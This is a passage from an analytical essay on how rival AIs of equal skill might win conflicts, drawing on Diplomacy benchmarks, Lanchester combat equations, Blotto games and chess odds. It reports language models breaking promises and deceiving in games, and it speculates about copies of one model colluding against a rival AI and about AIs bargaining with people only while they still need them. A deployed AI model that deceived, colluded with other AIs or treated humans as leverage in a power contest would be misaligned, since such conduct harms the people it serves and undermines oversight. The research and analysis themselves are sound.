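They saw the same problem in a longer game called Gifting. Each player starts with five chips and on every turn must give one to another player or discard it. Whoever finishes with the most chips wins, and tied winners share the prize. Two players who give each other chips will beat the third, but each would gain more by accepting a gift and not returning it. Three learning programs ended up discarding all their chips, which is a three-way draw. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that always returned gifts, its partner learned to give, and the two shared the prize.

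The researchers then let the programs sign contracts that the game enforced. When only two of the three programs could sign, they consistently shut out the third. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, and their results fluctuated throughout training. Programs also learned to keep contracts backed only by a fine, but the researchers had to push them into signing during training because early failures would otherwise have taught them never to sign.

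### Pluribus, Diplodocus and Cicero

The missing guarantee doesn't always matter in practice. In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced Pluribus, a program that beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. It learned by playing against copies of itself, using methods related to those used for two-player poker. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

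Six-player poker leaves little room for alliances, which probably explains much of this success. The rules forbid cooperation, and most players fold early, so a hand often becomes a contest between two players. In a second test, one professional played against five copies of Pluribus. The copies didn't know who their opponents were, so they couldn't deliberately help each other. If they had recognised one another and shared information about their cards, the professional would have faced a coalition.

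Alliances are central to the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. It has no dice and every army is equally strong, so players usually need support from another unit, often another player's, to take a defended territory. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that players have to form coalitions even though the game is zero-sum, and that their private agreements aren't binding.

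Diplodocus, one of two Diplomacy programs Meta built in 2022, played a version without talking, in which players have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the professional player Zijlstra recalls playing Austria against it. Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of Austria's home territories early, which people often treat as an act of war. It later attacked there again and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra said that Diplodocus "really pushed the skill ceiling" of this version, so experienced human players had not been close to the limit.

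The other program, Cicero, negotiated in ordinary language. It scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later analysis credited this mainly to better strategy and less to communication. Cicero's results are therefore better evidence for the value of strategic skill in a game of alliances than for the value of skill at talking.

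### Alliances between language models

Duffy and colleagues tested whether general-purpose language models could play Diplomacy without special training. Each model played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. The researchers tracked the promises of four models, which on average broke between 35% and 51% of them. The models broke most promises to support another player or join an attack, but kept most promises to stay neutral. Some apparent betrayals may have been mistakes, because models often gave orders that the rules didn't allow.

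A player's relations with the other powers usually worsened as it grew, which makes it harder for a leader to keep its allies. OpenAI's o3 was an exception and stayed on good terms with the others even with a large army. This may have lowered its score, since it scored only slightly more than Kimi-K2, another strong model, when players could talk, but clearly more when they couldn't. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, scores can understate a difference in skill when players form alliances.

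In the AI Diplomacy contest that Every reported on in 2025, seven models at a time competed for control of the map. In their summary of 18 models on Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page, the organisers report that o3 won by lying to and betraying other players, while Claude 4 Opus never betrayed anyone, even when losing.

These rankings are not very stable. Every's *To Improve LLMs Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* reports that instructions to play more aggressively turned GPT-5 from a weak player into a strong one. In Duffy and colleagues' experiments, similar instructions raised Devstral-Small's wins from three in ten games to nine in ten. The five best models on CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* scoreboard score between 57% and 60%, and o3 is just behind Gemini 3 Pro and just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5.

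For newer models, the best evidence on what alliances are worth comes from O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*. Four players fight over a small map, and each has a secret goal of conquering two of its regions. They can make private deals, but nothing enforces them. O'Neill and colleagues drew players from a pool of six models and changed how one player in each game could negotiate:

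| Change to one player | Share of games it won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| Not allowed to negotiate | 12.3% |
| Told to deal with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| Told to negotiate more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive others when necessary | 32.7% |

Every row used the same underlying models, so access to partners and a willingness to deceive them made a large difference without any change in ability. In one game, the eventual winner persuaded one ally to attack another, pretended to forgive a betrayal, and then betrayed its remaining ally. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, deceived its partners in 31% of negotiations but still kept 78% of its agreements, compared with 65% for human players.

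Offering to cooperate isn't enough to win. In *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026), eleven models played 30 games in which only one could survive. Grok 4.1 Fast won 43% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept proposing alliances and telling the other players where it was, though they had no reason to keep a promise. However, 30 games is a small sample, and the models also differed in other ways.

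### Several equally capable AIs

If three AIs of equal ability fought over the same resources, any two of them might be able to defeat the third. Even if all three played perfectly, knowing the rules and everyone's strength wouldn't be enough to predict the winner. The result could depend on which two could talk in private, make promises the other believed, and recognise each other as partners in time.

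Recognizing allies matters most when they have to hide. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a social deception game in which a secret team tries to kill the other players before they identify and execute its leader. Members of the secret team know each other from the start, while everyone else has to work out whom to trust. Patel concludes that current models are good enough to run a conspiracy, though the other players sometimes reason together and expose it.

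Copies of one model might have a similar head start, since each would know how the others think. That knowledge wouldn't make them allies if each wanted the resources for itself. The three programs in Gifting all learned the same way and still failed to cooperate without enforceable contracts. But copies that wanted the same outcome would have no reason to betray each other, and two of them could form a coalition against an equally capable rival before it found a partner.

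A much weaker party could also decide the result. People might be unable to defeat either of two rival AIs but still control enough computers or power stations to determine which one wins. Both AIs would then have a reason to bargain with people, but only while neither could win without human help.

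## Models of combat in which numbers decide between equal commanders

Two AIs with the same abilities could still enter a conflict with different numbers of drones, ships or other weapons. In a battle such a difference tends to grow, because the side that is ahead loses its forces more slowly. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for this effect in 1916, which predict losses from the numbers and effectiveness of each side. In these equations, the larger of two equally effective sides always wins, and how much of it survives depends on whether all its units can fight at once.

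### The square law and the linear law

Suppose Red has R units, each of which destroys r blue units a day, and Blue has B units, each of which destroys b red units a day. Each side's losses are then proportional to the other side's numbers:

dR/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −rR

Over a short time t, Red loses bBt units, so R² falls by about 2R × bBt. Blue loses rRt units, so B² falls by about 2B × rRt. So rR² and bB² both fall by the same amount, 2rbRBt, and the difference between them never changes, which is Lanchester's square law. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls rR² and bB² the sides' fighting strengths.

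If 1,000 red units fight 800 equally effective blue ones, R² − B² starts at 1,000,000 − 640,000 = 360,000. It must still be 360,000 when Blue has nothing left, so Red finishes with 600 units. Red has lost 400 units and destroyed 800. If each unit destroys a tenth of an enemy unit a day, the battle goes like this:

| Day | Red units | Blue units | Red units for each blue one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 800 | 1.25 |
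| 5 | 711 | 381 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 603 | 59 | 10 |

The square law applies when every unit can aim at any enemy and switch to a new target after destroying one. Lanchester thought ancient battles were different, because soldiers with swords mostly fought one opponent at a time while extra soldiers waited. If the two sides are equally good at duels, they lose soldiers one for one, so a force of 1,000 that destroys a force of 800 has 200 soldiers left.

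The same linear law applies to artillery that fires blindly into an area where the enemy is hiding. The number of hits depends on both how many guns are firing and how many targets are in the area, so each side's losses are proportional to R × B. The two sides' losses therefore stay in a fixed ratio, which is one to one if they are equally effective.

The laws differ in how much skill or better weapons can make up for smaller numbers. Under the linear law, a force half the enemy's size needs twice the effectiveness to fight to a draw. Under the square law it needs four times the effectiveness, because it has half as many units shooting and each of them takes twice as much fire. To win, it needs more than four times (*Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts*, 2008). Under the square law, being 10% more effective is worth only about 5% more units.

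### What "equal commanders" means

The equations have no term for commanders, so skill can only affect r and b, which stay constant throughout the battle. Equal commanders are therefore those whose units are equally effective. Both send all their units into one large fight and continue until one side has none left.

A good commander would try to avoid such a fight when outnumbered. Suppose Blue, with 800 units, fights Red's 1,000 in two groups of 500, one after the other. Blue beats the first group with about 625 units left, since 800² − 500² = 390,000, and then beats the second with about 374 left. MacKay shows that splitting an enemy into N equal groups divides its fighting strength by N. The larger force is therefore sure to win only if its commander can prevent the split, which the equations assume.

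These models also leave out terrain, supply, surprise and retreat. Real armies usually withdraw or surrender long before they lose their last unit. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) notes that the basic square law also assumes that all units are exposed to each other and that neither side receives reinforcements.

The model also leaves out chance, which is easy to add. Suppose units fall one at a time, and each side's chance of suffering the next loss is proportional to the other side's current numbers. With 10 units against 8, the smaller side wins about 21% of battles. With 100 against 80, it wins about 0.5%, and with 1,000 against 800, practically never. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) explains that the weaker side can win only if the two sides first become roughly equal during the battle, after which each has about an even chance. This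 almost never happens in a large battle, because the luck in hundreds of separate losses averages out. Luck that affects a whole force at once, such as a storm, wouldn't average out.

### Tests against real battles

The best-known test of Lanchester's square law uses the Battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. About 21,500 Japanese soldiers defended the island, and the Americans landed 73,000 troops over six days. Engel's *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954) added these landings to the square-law equations and found that the equations described the battle well. Stymfal's *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (2022) repeated the calculation. In Engel's version, a Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as an American one. But there were 3.4 times as many Americans, and squaring that ratio gives about 11.5, so the Americans still had more than twice the fighting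 strength.

Researchers measure the fit of such models with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. Engel's version has an R² of 0.994, but Stymfal found that many other versions of the equations also score above 0.99, and even the linear law reaches 0.90. Nobody has daily figures for Japanese losses, so the test covers only the number of Americans still fighting, which is easy to fit because it changes smoothly. When Stymfal calculated Japanese effectiveness separately for each day, it varied widely and tended to fall, though the square law assumes that it is constant.

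Later researchers had daily figures for both sides in two other Second World War battles, the 1943 tank battle at Kursk and the German offensive in the Ardennes that began in December 1944. Their results disagree. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, found that the linear law fits data from ten days of the Ardennes campaign. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used data from the whole campaign, added air attacks and concluded that neither law fits.

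Lucas and Turkes (2004) explain the disagreement in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*. They found that many versions of the equations fit these battles about equally well, and that none of the basic laws fits them well. One version they tried is the logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, as they might in an epidemic. The table includes figures from Lucas and Turkes and from a study by Lucas and Dinges, as reported by Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010) in *Putting the art before the force*.

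| Data | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, American troop numbers | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Ardennes, daily losses | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Kursk, daily losses | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Kursk, only units in combat that day | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Kursk, split into four phases | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |

The first row isn't comparable with the others, since daily losses are much harder to fit than total numbers. The three laws' high scores in the last row are weak evidence for them, because a model that ignores force sizes and just uses the average losses in each phase also scores 0.8. The phases were a German attack on prepared defences, an attack on hastily built ones, a defence against a counterattack, and a withdrawal. Lucas and Dinges (2004), in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations*,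 conclude that the phase of the battle and the status of the units explain much more than the choice of law.

Pincombe and colleagues found that on days at Kursk when the Soviets had more troops in combat relative to the Germans, they also lost more troops relative to the Germans. The square law predicts the opposite. Commanders may send more troops where they expect the heaviest losses, but Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this accounts for the pattern. The amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to how many German soldiers were in combat, contrary to the laws' assumption that more soldiers means more shooting.

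Numbers don't predict winners very well either. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, examined 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944 and compared them with an earlier study of battles from 1618 to 1905. The ratio of forces was not a good guide to who won in either set. Fain concluded that tactics had an important influence on the results. When the defenders held fortified positions, for example, each one caused losses at almost three times the rate of each attacker.

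All these battles were between armies that differed in skill, weapons and position as well as in size. A small army may also avoid battles it expects to lose, so it tends to fight when it has some other advantage. The tests are therefore good evidence that Lanchester's equations can't predict a particular battle from numbers alone. They are much weaker evidence of how much numbers matter when everything else is equal, because no historical battle has met that condition.

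### Biddle's case for how forces are used

The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks the main thing missing from such models is force employment, the tactics and doctrine with which an army uses its troops and weapons. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), Biddle's 2004 book *Military Power* sorts explanations of victory into those based on numbers, technology and force employment. Biddle found none of them proven. Predictions from force employment had a poor record too, partly because analysts usually relied on subjective judgment, and the book tries to make explanations based on it more rigorous.

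Biddle argues that by 1914, weapons had become so deadly that soldiers who crossed open ground in a mass were likely to die. The armies that coped best learned to use cover, spread out, move in small groups and fire on the enemy to keep it from shooting while others advanced. They also defended in depth and held troops in reserve. Biddle calls this the modern system. An army that hasn't mastered the system may lose its numerical advantage before it can use that advantage, so superior numbers can be decisive or nearly irrelevant.

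Biddle uses as evidence three cases that, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, seem to favour explanations based on numbers or technology: Germany's breakthrough on the Somme in 1918, Britain's failed attempt to break out of Normandy in Operation Goodwood in 1944, and the 1991 Gulf War. Before the Gulf War, the closest prominent forecast of American losses was more than twice the actual figure, and most were more than ten times too high. Biddle also argues that the standard measures of national power predict military results no better than a coin toss.

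If two AIs both used their forces as well as possible, neither would gain an advantage from force employment, and numbers would arguably matter again. Biddle's own account partly supports this. The modern system gives an army a growing advantage over armies that lack it, but results between two armies that use it have changed surprisingly little over time.

Even so, the reply doesn't bring back the square law, because two armies that both hide and spread out make it hard for each other to aim. MacKay notes that tanks in dispersed, disguised positions can force an enemy to use unaimed fire. Both sides then fight under something closer to the linear law, in which an advantage in numbers is worth less. The reply also depends on equally skilled commanders making equivalent choices, which they may not do when they have to choose in secret.

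### Dividing forces among fronts

Suppose Red's 1,000 units and Blue's 800 fight on two fronts under the square law. MacKay points out that nothing changes if both sides split their forces in half. But if Red sends 500 units to each front while Blue sends 700 to one and 100 to the other, Blue wins the first front with 490 survivors and Red wins the second with 490, so Blue has drawn level despite starting with a fifth fewer units. If Red had guessed which front Blue would choose, it could have sent more units there and kept its lead.

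The Colonel Blotto game reduces this problem to choosing how to divide forces. Two players secretly distribute their units among several fronts, and whoever has more units on a front wins it. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) considers players with unequal numbers of units and counts equal forces on a front as a tie. Here is the game with two fronts when Red has three units and Blue has two. Each entry is the number of fronts Red wins minus the number it loses.

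| Red's split | Blue sends 2 and 0 | Blue sends 1 and 1 | Blue sends 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 0 and 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

If Blue knows Red's split, it can always hold Red to 0. So Red should choose between "2 and 1" and "1 and 2" by coin toss, which gives it an average of at least ½ whatever Blue does. Blue can hold Red to that average by also tossing a coin to choose which front gets both its units. The value of the game is therefore ½ to Red. Between perfect players, half of the games are draws and Red wins the rest.

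On two fronts, Blue can never come out ahead, because Red can always outnumber Blue's whole force on one of them. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) finds that this holds even when the weaker side knows more about what each front is worth. On three fronts, the smaller force can win. If Red sends nine units as 3, 3 and 3, Blue can send eight as 4, 4 and 0 and take two fronts. Red can prevent this by splitting its forces evenly if it has at least 1.5 times Blue's total. With 12 units split as 4, 4 and 4, for example, Red can't lose to Blue's eight, because Blue would need ten to win two fronts. With five equally valuable fronts, an even split is safe if Red has at least five-thirds of Blue's total.

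To see what a larger budget is worth on average, it helps to use General Lotto, a simpler version of the game. *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2024) explains that players in this version have to keep within their budgets only on average. Suppose Red can afford an average of 10 units a front and Blue 8:

1. Red sends each front a random number of units between 0 and 20, with every amount equally likely.
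2. If Blue sends x units to a front, it then wins with probability x/20. With an average of 8 units, it can't win more than 40% of the fronts.
3. Blue can reach 40% by abandoning one front in five and copying Red's method on the others. This costs it 4/5 × 10 = 8 units a front.

In general, the weaker side's share of the fronts is half the ratio of its budget to its rival's. A side with half its rival's budget abandons half the fronts and wins a quarter of all fronts. Rubinstein-Salzedo and Zhu (2017), in *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game*, credit Roberson with finding the payoffs of the original Blotto game for every pair of budgets in 2006. These payoffs match those of General Lotto if there are at least three equally valuable fronts and the budgets aren't too far apart.

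A side with 1,000 units against 800 thus wins a single battle under the square law, but only 60% of the fronts in this game. The weaker side does better here because it can concede some fronts by sending no units there, while the stronger side wastes units on fronts it wins easily. If two equal AIs could attack each other in many separate places, such as different networks, factories or supply routes, the one with modestly fewer resources would probably still make substantial gains. If everything depended on one place, the weaker side could not make up for losing there by winning elsewhere.

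### When striking first beats numbers

Lanchester's equations treat a battle as a steady exchange of fire, but warships with missiles can do enormous damage in a single salvo. *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, by the naval officer Wayne Hughes (1995), instead calculates the damage from each salvo. It subtracts the missiles the defenders shoot down from those that would otherwise hit, then divides by the number of hits needed to put one ship out of action.

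Suppose a fleet of ten ships meets a fleet of eight. In each salvo, every ship fires four accurate missiles and can shoot down two incoming ones. Two hits put a ship out of action. If the smaller fleet fires first, it fires 32 missiles and the larger fleet shoots down 20. The other 12 put six ships out of action. The four ships left can fire only 16 missiles, all of which the smaller fleet shoots down. The smaller fleet's second salvo then puts those four ships out of action.

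| Who fires first | Left of the ten ships | Left of the eight ships |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 4 | 0 |
| The fleet of ten | 10 | 0 |
| The fleet of eight | 0 | 8 |

The ships and crews are identical in every row. Numbers decide the battle if both fleets fire together, but firing first matters more than a 25% advantage in numbers. Firing first can't make up for every disadvantage, though. If the smaller fleet had only five ships and fired first, the larger fleet would shoot down all 20 of its missiles.

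If the fleets have ten ships each and fire at the same time, both are wiped out. If one fires first, it wins without losing a ship. A commander who expects the other side to fire therefore has a strong reason to fire first, as in Fearon's example of the two gunslingers. If each ship could shoot down four missiles instead of two, no salvo between equal fleets would do any damage, so firing first would give no advantage.

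The fleet that fires first is usually the one that found the other first. Two equal AIs could search equally well and still find each other at different times, so luck or a better-placed sensor could decide the battle. In the earlier example with two copies of one fog-of-war chess program, hidden information similarly decided some games in a few moves. A lead in numbers protects a side from this kind of luck only if the lead is large enough to survive the first strike.

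### Drone swarms

Researchers now apply similar models to swarms of autonomous drones, which can share information about targets and so concentrate their fire as the square law requires. Drones also move, which Lanchester's equations do not model. In one scenario in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), a defending swarm flies straight at the centre of an attacking one, while the attackers steer around the defenders to reach a valuable target.

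*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) calculates how many defenders such a target needs against 50 attackers whose weapons have a longer range. The attackers avoid the defenders, so a computer can place the defenders where they will push the swarm off course. In the simplest version of the model, 21 defenders are enough, but destroyed defenders keep pushing the attackers away, and the computed placements exploit this. Two versions that link a defender's influence to its survival require about 52 and 65 defenders.

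The swarms are the same size in all three versions, but changing one assumption about destroyed drones triples the number of defenders needed. A more capable planner wouldn't necessarily avoid this error, because better optimisation also exploits the flaws in a model more thoroughly. Two equally capable AIs that relied on different models could also disagree about who would win. With 30 defenders, a defending AI that relied on the simplest version would expect to hold out, while an attacking AI that relied on either of the others would expect to break through. In Fearon's model, a disagreement like this can leave no deal that both sides would accept.

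## How much material, speed or preparation makes up for a gap in skill

Two rival AIs would almost never be exactly equal. One might plan slightly better while the other had more resources, faster hardware or more time to prepare. The best measurements of how much one advantage makes up for another come from chess, because strong players often give weaker ones odds by starting the game without some of their own pieces.

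### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, titotal, who is rated about 1100, played Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3549. From a normal start, a gap that large gives the weaker player roughly a one-in-a-million chance. Titotal lost one game in ten when Stockfish played without its queen, and they split four games when it played without its two bishops. When Stockfish was missing a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win.

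By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, but having two extra bishops helped titotal far more than having an extra rook. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so Stockfish was playing on nearly equal terms until then, and it usually won back most of the difference before the extra rook could take part.

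The extra queen was useful immediately, and equal trades made it more useful. titotal started with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides had lost their knights and bishops, titotal led 27 to 18, or by 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left for setting traps.

titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks a handicap is worth more the better the players are. Kaufman, rated about 2400, would expect an even match after giving a knight to someone rated 1800. An 1800 player could do the same against a 1400, and an 1100 against a 900. An extra knight thus makes up for 600 rating points in the first case and 200 in the last. For average eight-year-olds, Kaufman puts it at perhaps 50, because they lose pieces by accident so often that one more hardly matters. If this pattern continues above the human range, a small lead in resources should matter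 more between two strong AIs than between two people, since neither AI would often give it back.

### Programs trained to play with fewer pieces

titotal's results may understate how large a material deficit skill can overcome, because Stockfish's neural network never trained for games that start without a queen. Stockfish also chooses moves by assuming strong replies, but a losing player may do better with an objectively worse move that is harder to answer.

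The developers of Leela Chess Zero built versions of it for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they retrained a network on games in which Leela gave a knight to a program imitating strong human players. In an unofficial match at the same odds, the new version beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Komodo Dragon, a strong conventional program, had scored 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three such matches against grandmasters. By the Elo formula, the two results are about 400 points apart. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different, but it supports the objection to using standard Stockfish.

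Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in these games, creating and keeping tension matters much more than finding the best moves, and that Leela often gives up a few more pawns to keep the tension. Leela also avoids the even trades that titotal relied on. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, considers avoiding them the right policy against any opponent, because trailing 8 to 9 in material is better than trailing 4 to 5. In the developers' tests against programs trained on human games, the specialised versions of Leela did far better than normal ones. Kaufman expects a smaller benefit against conventional programs, so some of Leela's success against people might not carry over to a contest between AIs.

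Leela takes only a second or two per move even in long games, so a longer time limit mainly helps the human. The results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from Kaufman's posts in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

| What Leela gave up | Human's time | Opponent | Leela's score |
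|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 minute | Players rated over 3000 on Lichess at this speed | 81% |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 41% |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 75% |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Tournament players with an average rating of 2166 | 71% |
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 94% |
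| Knight | A long "classical" limit | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | 44% |

At rook odds, Leela scored about as well against elite grandmasters in fast games as against players rated about 550 points lower in slow games. Adjusted for the small difference in scores, the extra time was worth about 590 rating points to the humans. In a 60-move game, the slow time limit gives a player 24 times as much time as the fast one, so each doubling of time was worth roughly 130 points.

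An earlier post, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, concludes that anyone strong enough to win with an extra knight in a slow game has a "fair time control", a time limit at which the match would be even. Skill, material and time can substitute for one another, at least within limits.

The people who won still had to play very accurately. Lichess gives each player an accuracy score based on Stockfish's evaluations. In the Jerusalem tournament, nobody won a rook-odds game with a score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92%.

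Preparation also helped. Xiong, the only player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, had a losing record on his first day and credited his eventual win partly to earlier games against the queen-odds version. The knight-odds version plays ordinary openings, which people can study. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a win against it with an opening line from an earlier century.

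Leela's online record probably makes it look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, and that many play too fast because Leela does. The Jerusalem games are better evidence because the players were playing for prize money and used their time. Even the specialised versions can't overcome every handicap. Kaufman notes that the best players can beat Leela at queen odds if they get one extra minute, or one extra second per move.

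### What more computing time is worth

Programs also play better with more time. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) finds that between 1957 and 2019, each tenfold increase in chess programs' computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or 73 per doubling. Part of that gain must come from software, which also improved over the period. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points to the same pattern in Go programs, whose ratings rose by a roughly constant amount each time computing power multiplied by a given factor.

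In tests that change only the amount of computing, stronger programs gain less from having more of it. The first row below is for a small network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026). The other two are based on matches against Stockfish 17 from balanced openings, reported in Stockfish's *Useful data*.

| Program | Increase in computing | Elo gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Small experimental network | From 64 to 400 searches a move | 143 |
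| Stockfish 14 | From 10 to 40 seconds a game | 49 |
| Stockfish 14 | From 60 to 240 seconds a game | 26 |

Searching longer also improved the small network's play much more than training longer did. Late in the project, further training added 16 points at 64 searches a move but brought no lasting gain at 400.

Draws account for much of the shrinkage in gains, so the programs may have more room to improve than the shrinkage suggests. An older forum thread, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, includes the observation that the gain per doubling of processor time falls much less when draws are left out. Glickman describes a similar problem in correspondence chess, where top players draw so often that differences between them are hard to measure with the Elo system.

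Game pairs make the hidden difference visible. Stockfish 17 came out about three years after Stockfish 14, and these are the results of 35,840 pairs at each setting, all from balanced openings:

| Time per game for 17 | Time per game for 14 | Elo lead of 17 | Pairs 17 won | Level pairs | Pairs 17 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 108 | 19,151 | 16,073 | 616 |
| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 72 | 13,475 | 22,234 | 131 |
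| 60 seconds | 480 seconds | 7 | 2,169 | 32,949 | 722 |

In the longer games, Stockfish 17's Elo lead fell by a third, but Stockfish 17 won 103 game pairs for every one it lost, up from 31 in the shorter games. With more time, the older program was better at holding draws but even worse at winning. When both programs started from unbalanced openings, where draws are harder to get, the lead was almost the same at both speeds, 165 points in short games and 164 in long ones.

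Another measure of the gap is how much more time the weaker, older program needs to play as well as the stronger one. Stockfish's developers put this at about 6 times as much in the short games and 16 times as much in the long ones. By this measure the older program was further behind in the long games, though the Elo ratings from balanced openings suggest it was closer in those games.

In the 2016 forum thread *Doubling of time control*, one member guessed that at a rating of 3700 to 3800, the program Komodo would draw every game against itself and gain nothing from twice the time. Even if programs reach that point from balanced openings, they could still differ in skill, and the difference would show in games from less forgiving openings. New versions are still getting stronger. Stockfish 19 gains up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18 and wins more than three times as many game pairs as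 it loses, according to its release announcement.

### Speed in games that don't wait

Chess players take turns, so a faster player can't move twice in a row. In a real-time strategy game such as StarCraft II, both sides give orders continuously, so a player who gives them faster can win with a worse plan.

DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar showed how hard it is to separate speed from skill. In matches published by DeepMind in January 2019, it beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz 5–0. AlphaStar gave fewer orders per minute than Komincz on average, but in battles it could give short bursts of very precise orders that no human could match. DeepMind later limited the program to 22 actions in any five seconds. That version still ranked above 99.8% of active players, so its strength didn't depend entirely on speed.

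AlphaStar's battles partly answer Hoel's doubt that faster thinking would help much in StarCraft. The same units fight better when someone directs each one at the right moment. If one of two identical AIs ran on faster chips, or communicated with its drones with less delay, it could win fights between identical forces without planning better.

### When thinking longer also helps the opponent

More time is less useful if the opponent can use it too. A chess player's clock runs only on that player's turn, but both players can think the whole time. Seven presents a model of how this affects the timing of an attack.

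Suppose Alice can play safe, which is worth 0, or attack, which is worth 1 to her if Bob has no defence and at most 0 if he has one. The attack and the defence each take 4 units of analysis to prepare. Alice does 2 units per period and has up to four periods. Bob does 1 unit in each period that Alice spends thinking, and 1 more in a period of his own before he has to reply.

| Periods Alice thinks | Alice's analysis | Bob's analysis when he replies | What Alice can get |
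|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, because the attack isn't ready |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0, because the attack isn't ready |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1, because Bob has no defence |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0, because Bob can defend |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 0, because Bob can defend |

To succeed, Alice has to attack after exactly two periods. If Bob had done one unit of analysis before the game, his defence would be ready in time and no attack would succeed, whenever she made it. If he didn't see the attack coming and prepared for something else while Alice was thinking, he would have only the one unit of analysis from his own turn, and she could attack successfully at any time from the second period on. A small change in preparation or secrecy can therefore decide whether Alice has any chance.

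If Alice and Bob both do 2 units per period, Bob has also done 4 units when the attack is ready, and he will do 2 more on his own turn. Alice can therefore succeed only if the defence takes more than 6 units. In general, when equally fast players start unprepared, an attack works only if the defence takes more work to find than the attack, and the difference is more than the defender can do on his turn before replying.

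Equality also makes it harder to be sure that an attack is sound. Seven considers a player, Alice, who checks her opponent's possible replies one at a time. If both players check at the same speed, the opponent always gets further, because the opponent's turn comes afterwards. Alice can rule out a good reply only if she has time to examine every reply. Otherwise, she can't prove before she moves that her attack is sound, even if it is.

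The model assumes that each player can see the other's progress, which rivals would try hard to hide. It also takes as given how much of Bob's thinking goes into this attack. If he had to prepare for several possible attacks, he would need to divide his time among them, and the model doesn't cover how.

### Rivals a few months apart

Fogelson and colleagues write that developers of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, have often matched the best proprietary models within a year. They also explain why it is hard to tell whether such a gap between developers is growing or shrinking.

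Take two AI models that work through tasks step by step, where any mistake ruins the task. The follower makes twice as many mistakes as the leader, both now and later, when each has become ten times as reliable:

| | Mistakes per step (leader, follower) | Success on ten-step tasks | Length of task each finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.5%, 1% | 95%, 90% | 138 steps, 69 steps |
| Later | 0.05%, 0.1% | 99.5%, 99% | 1,386 steps, 693 steps |

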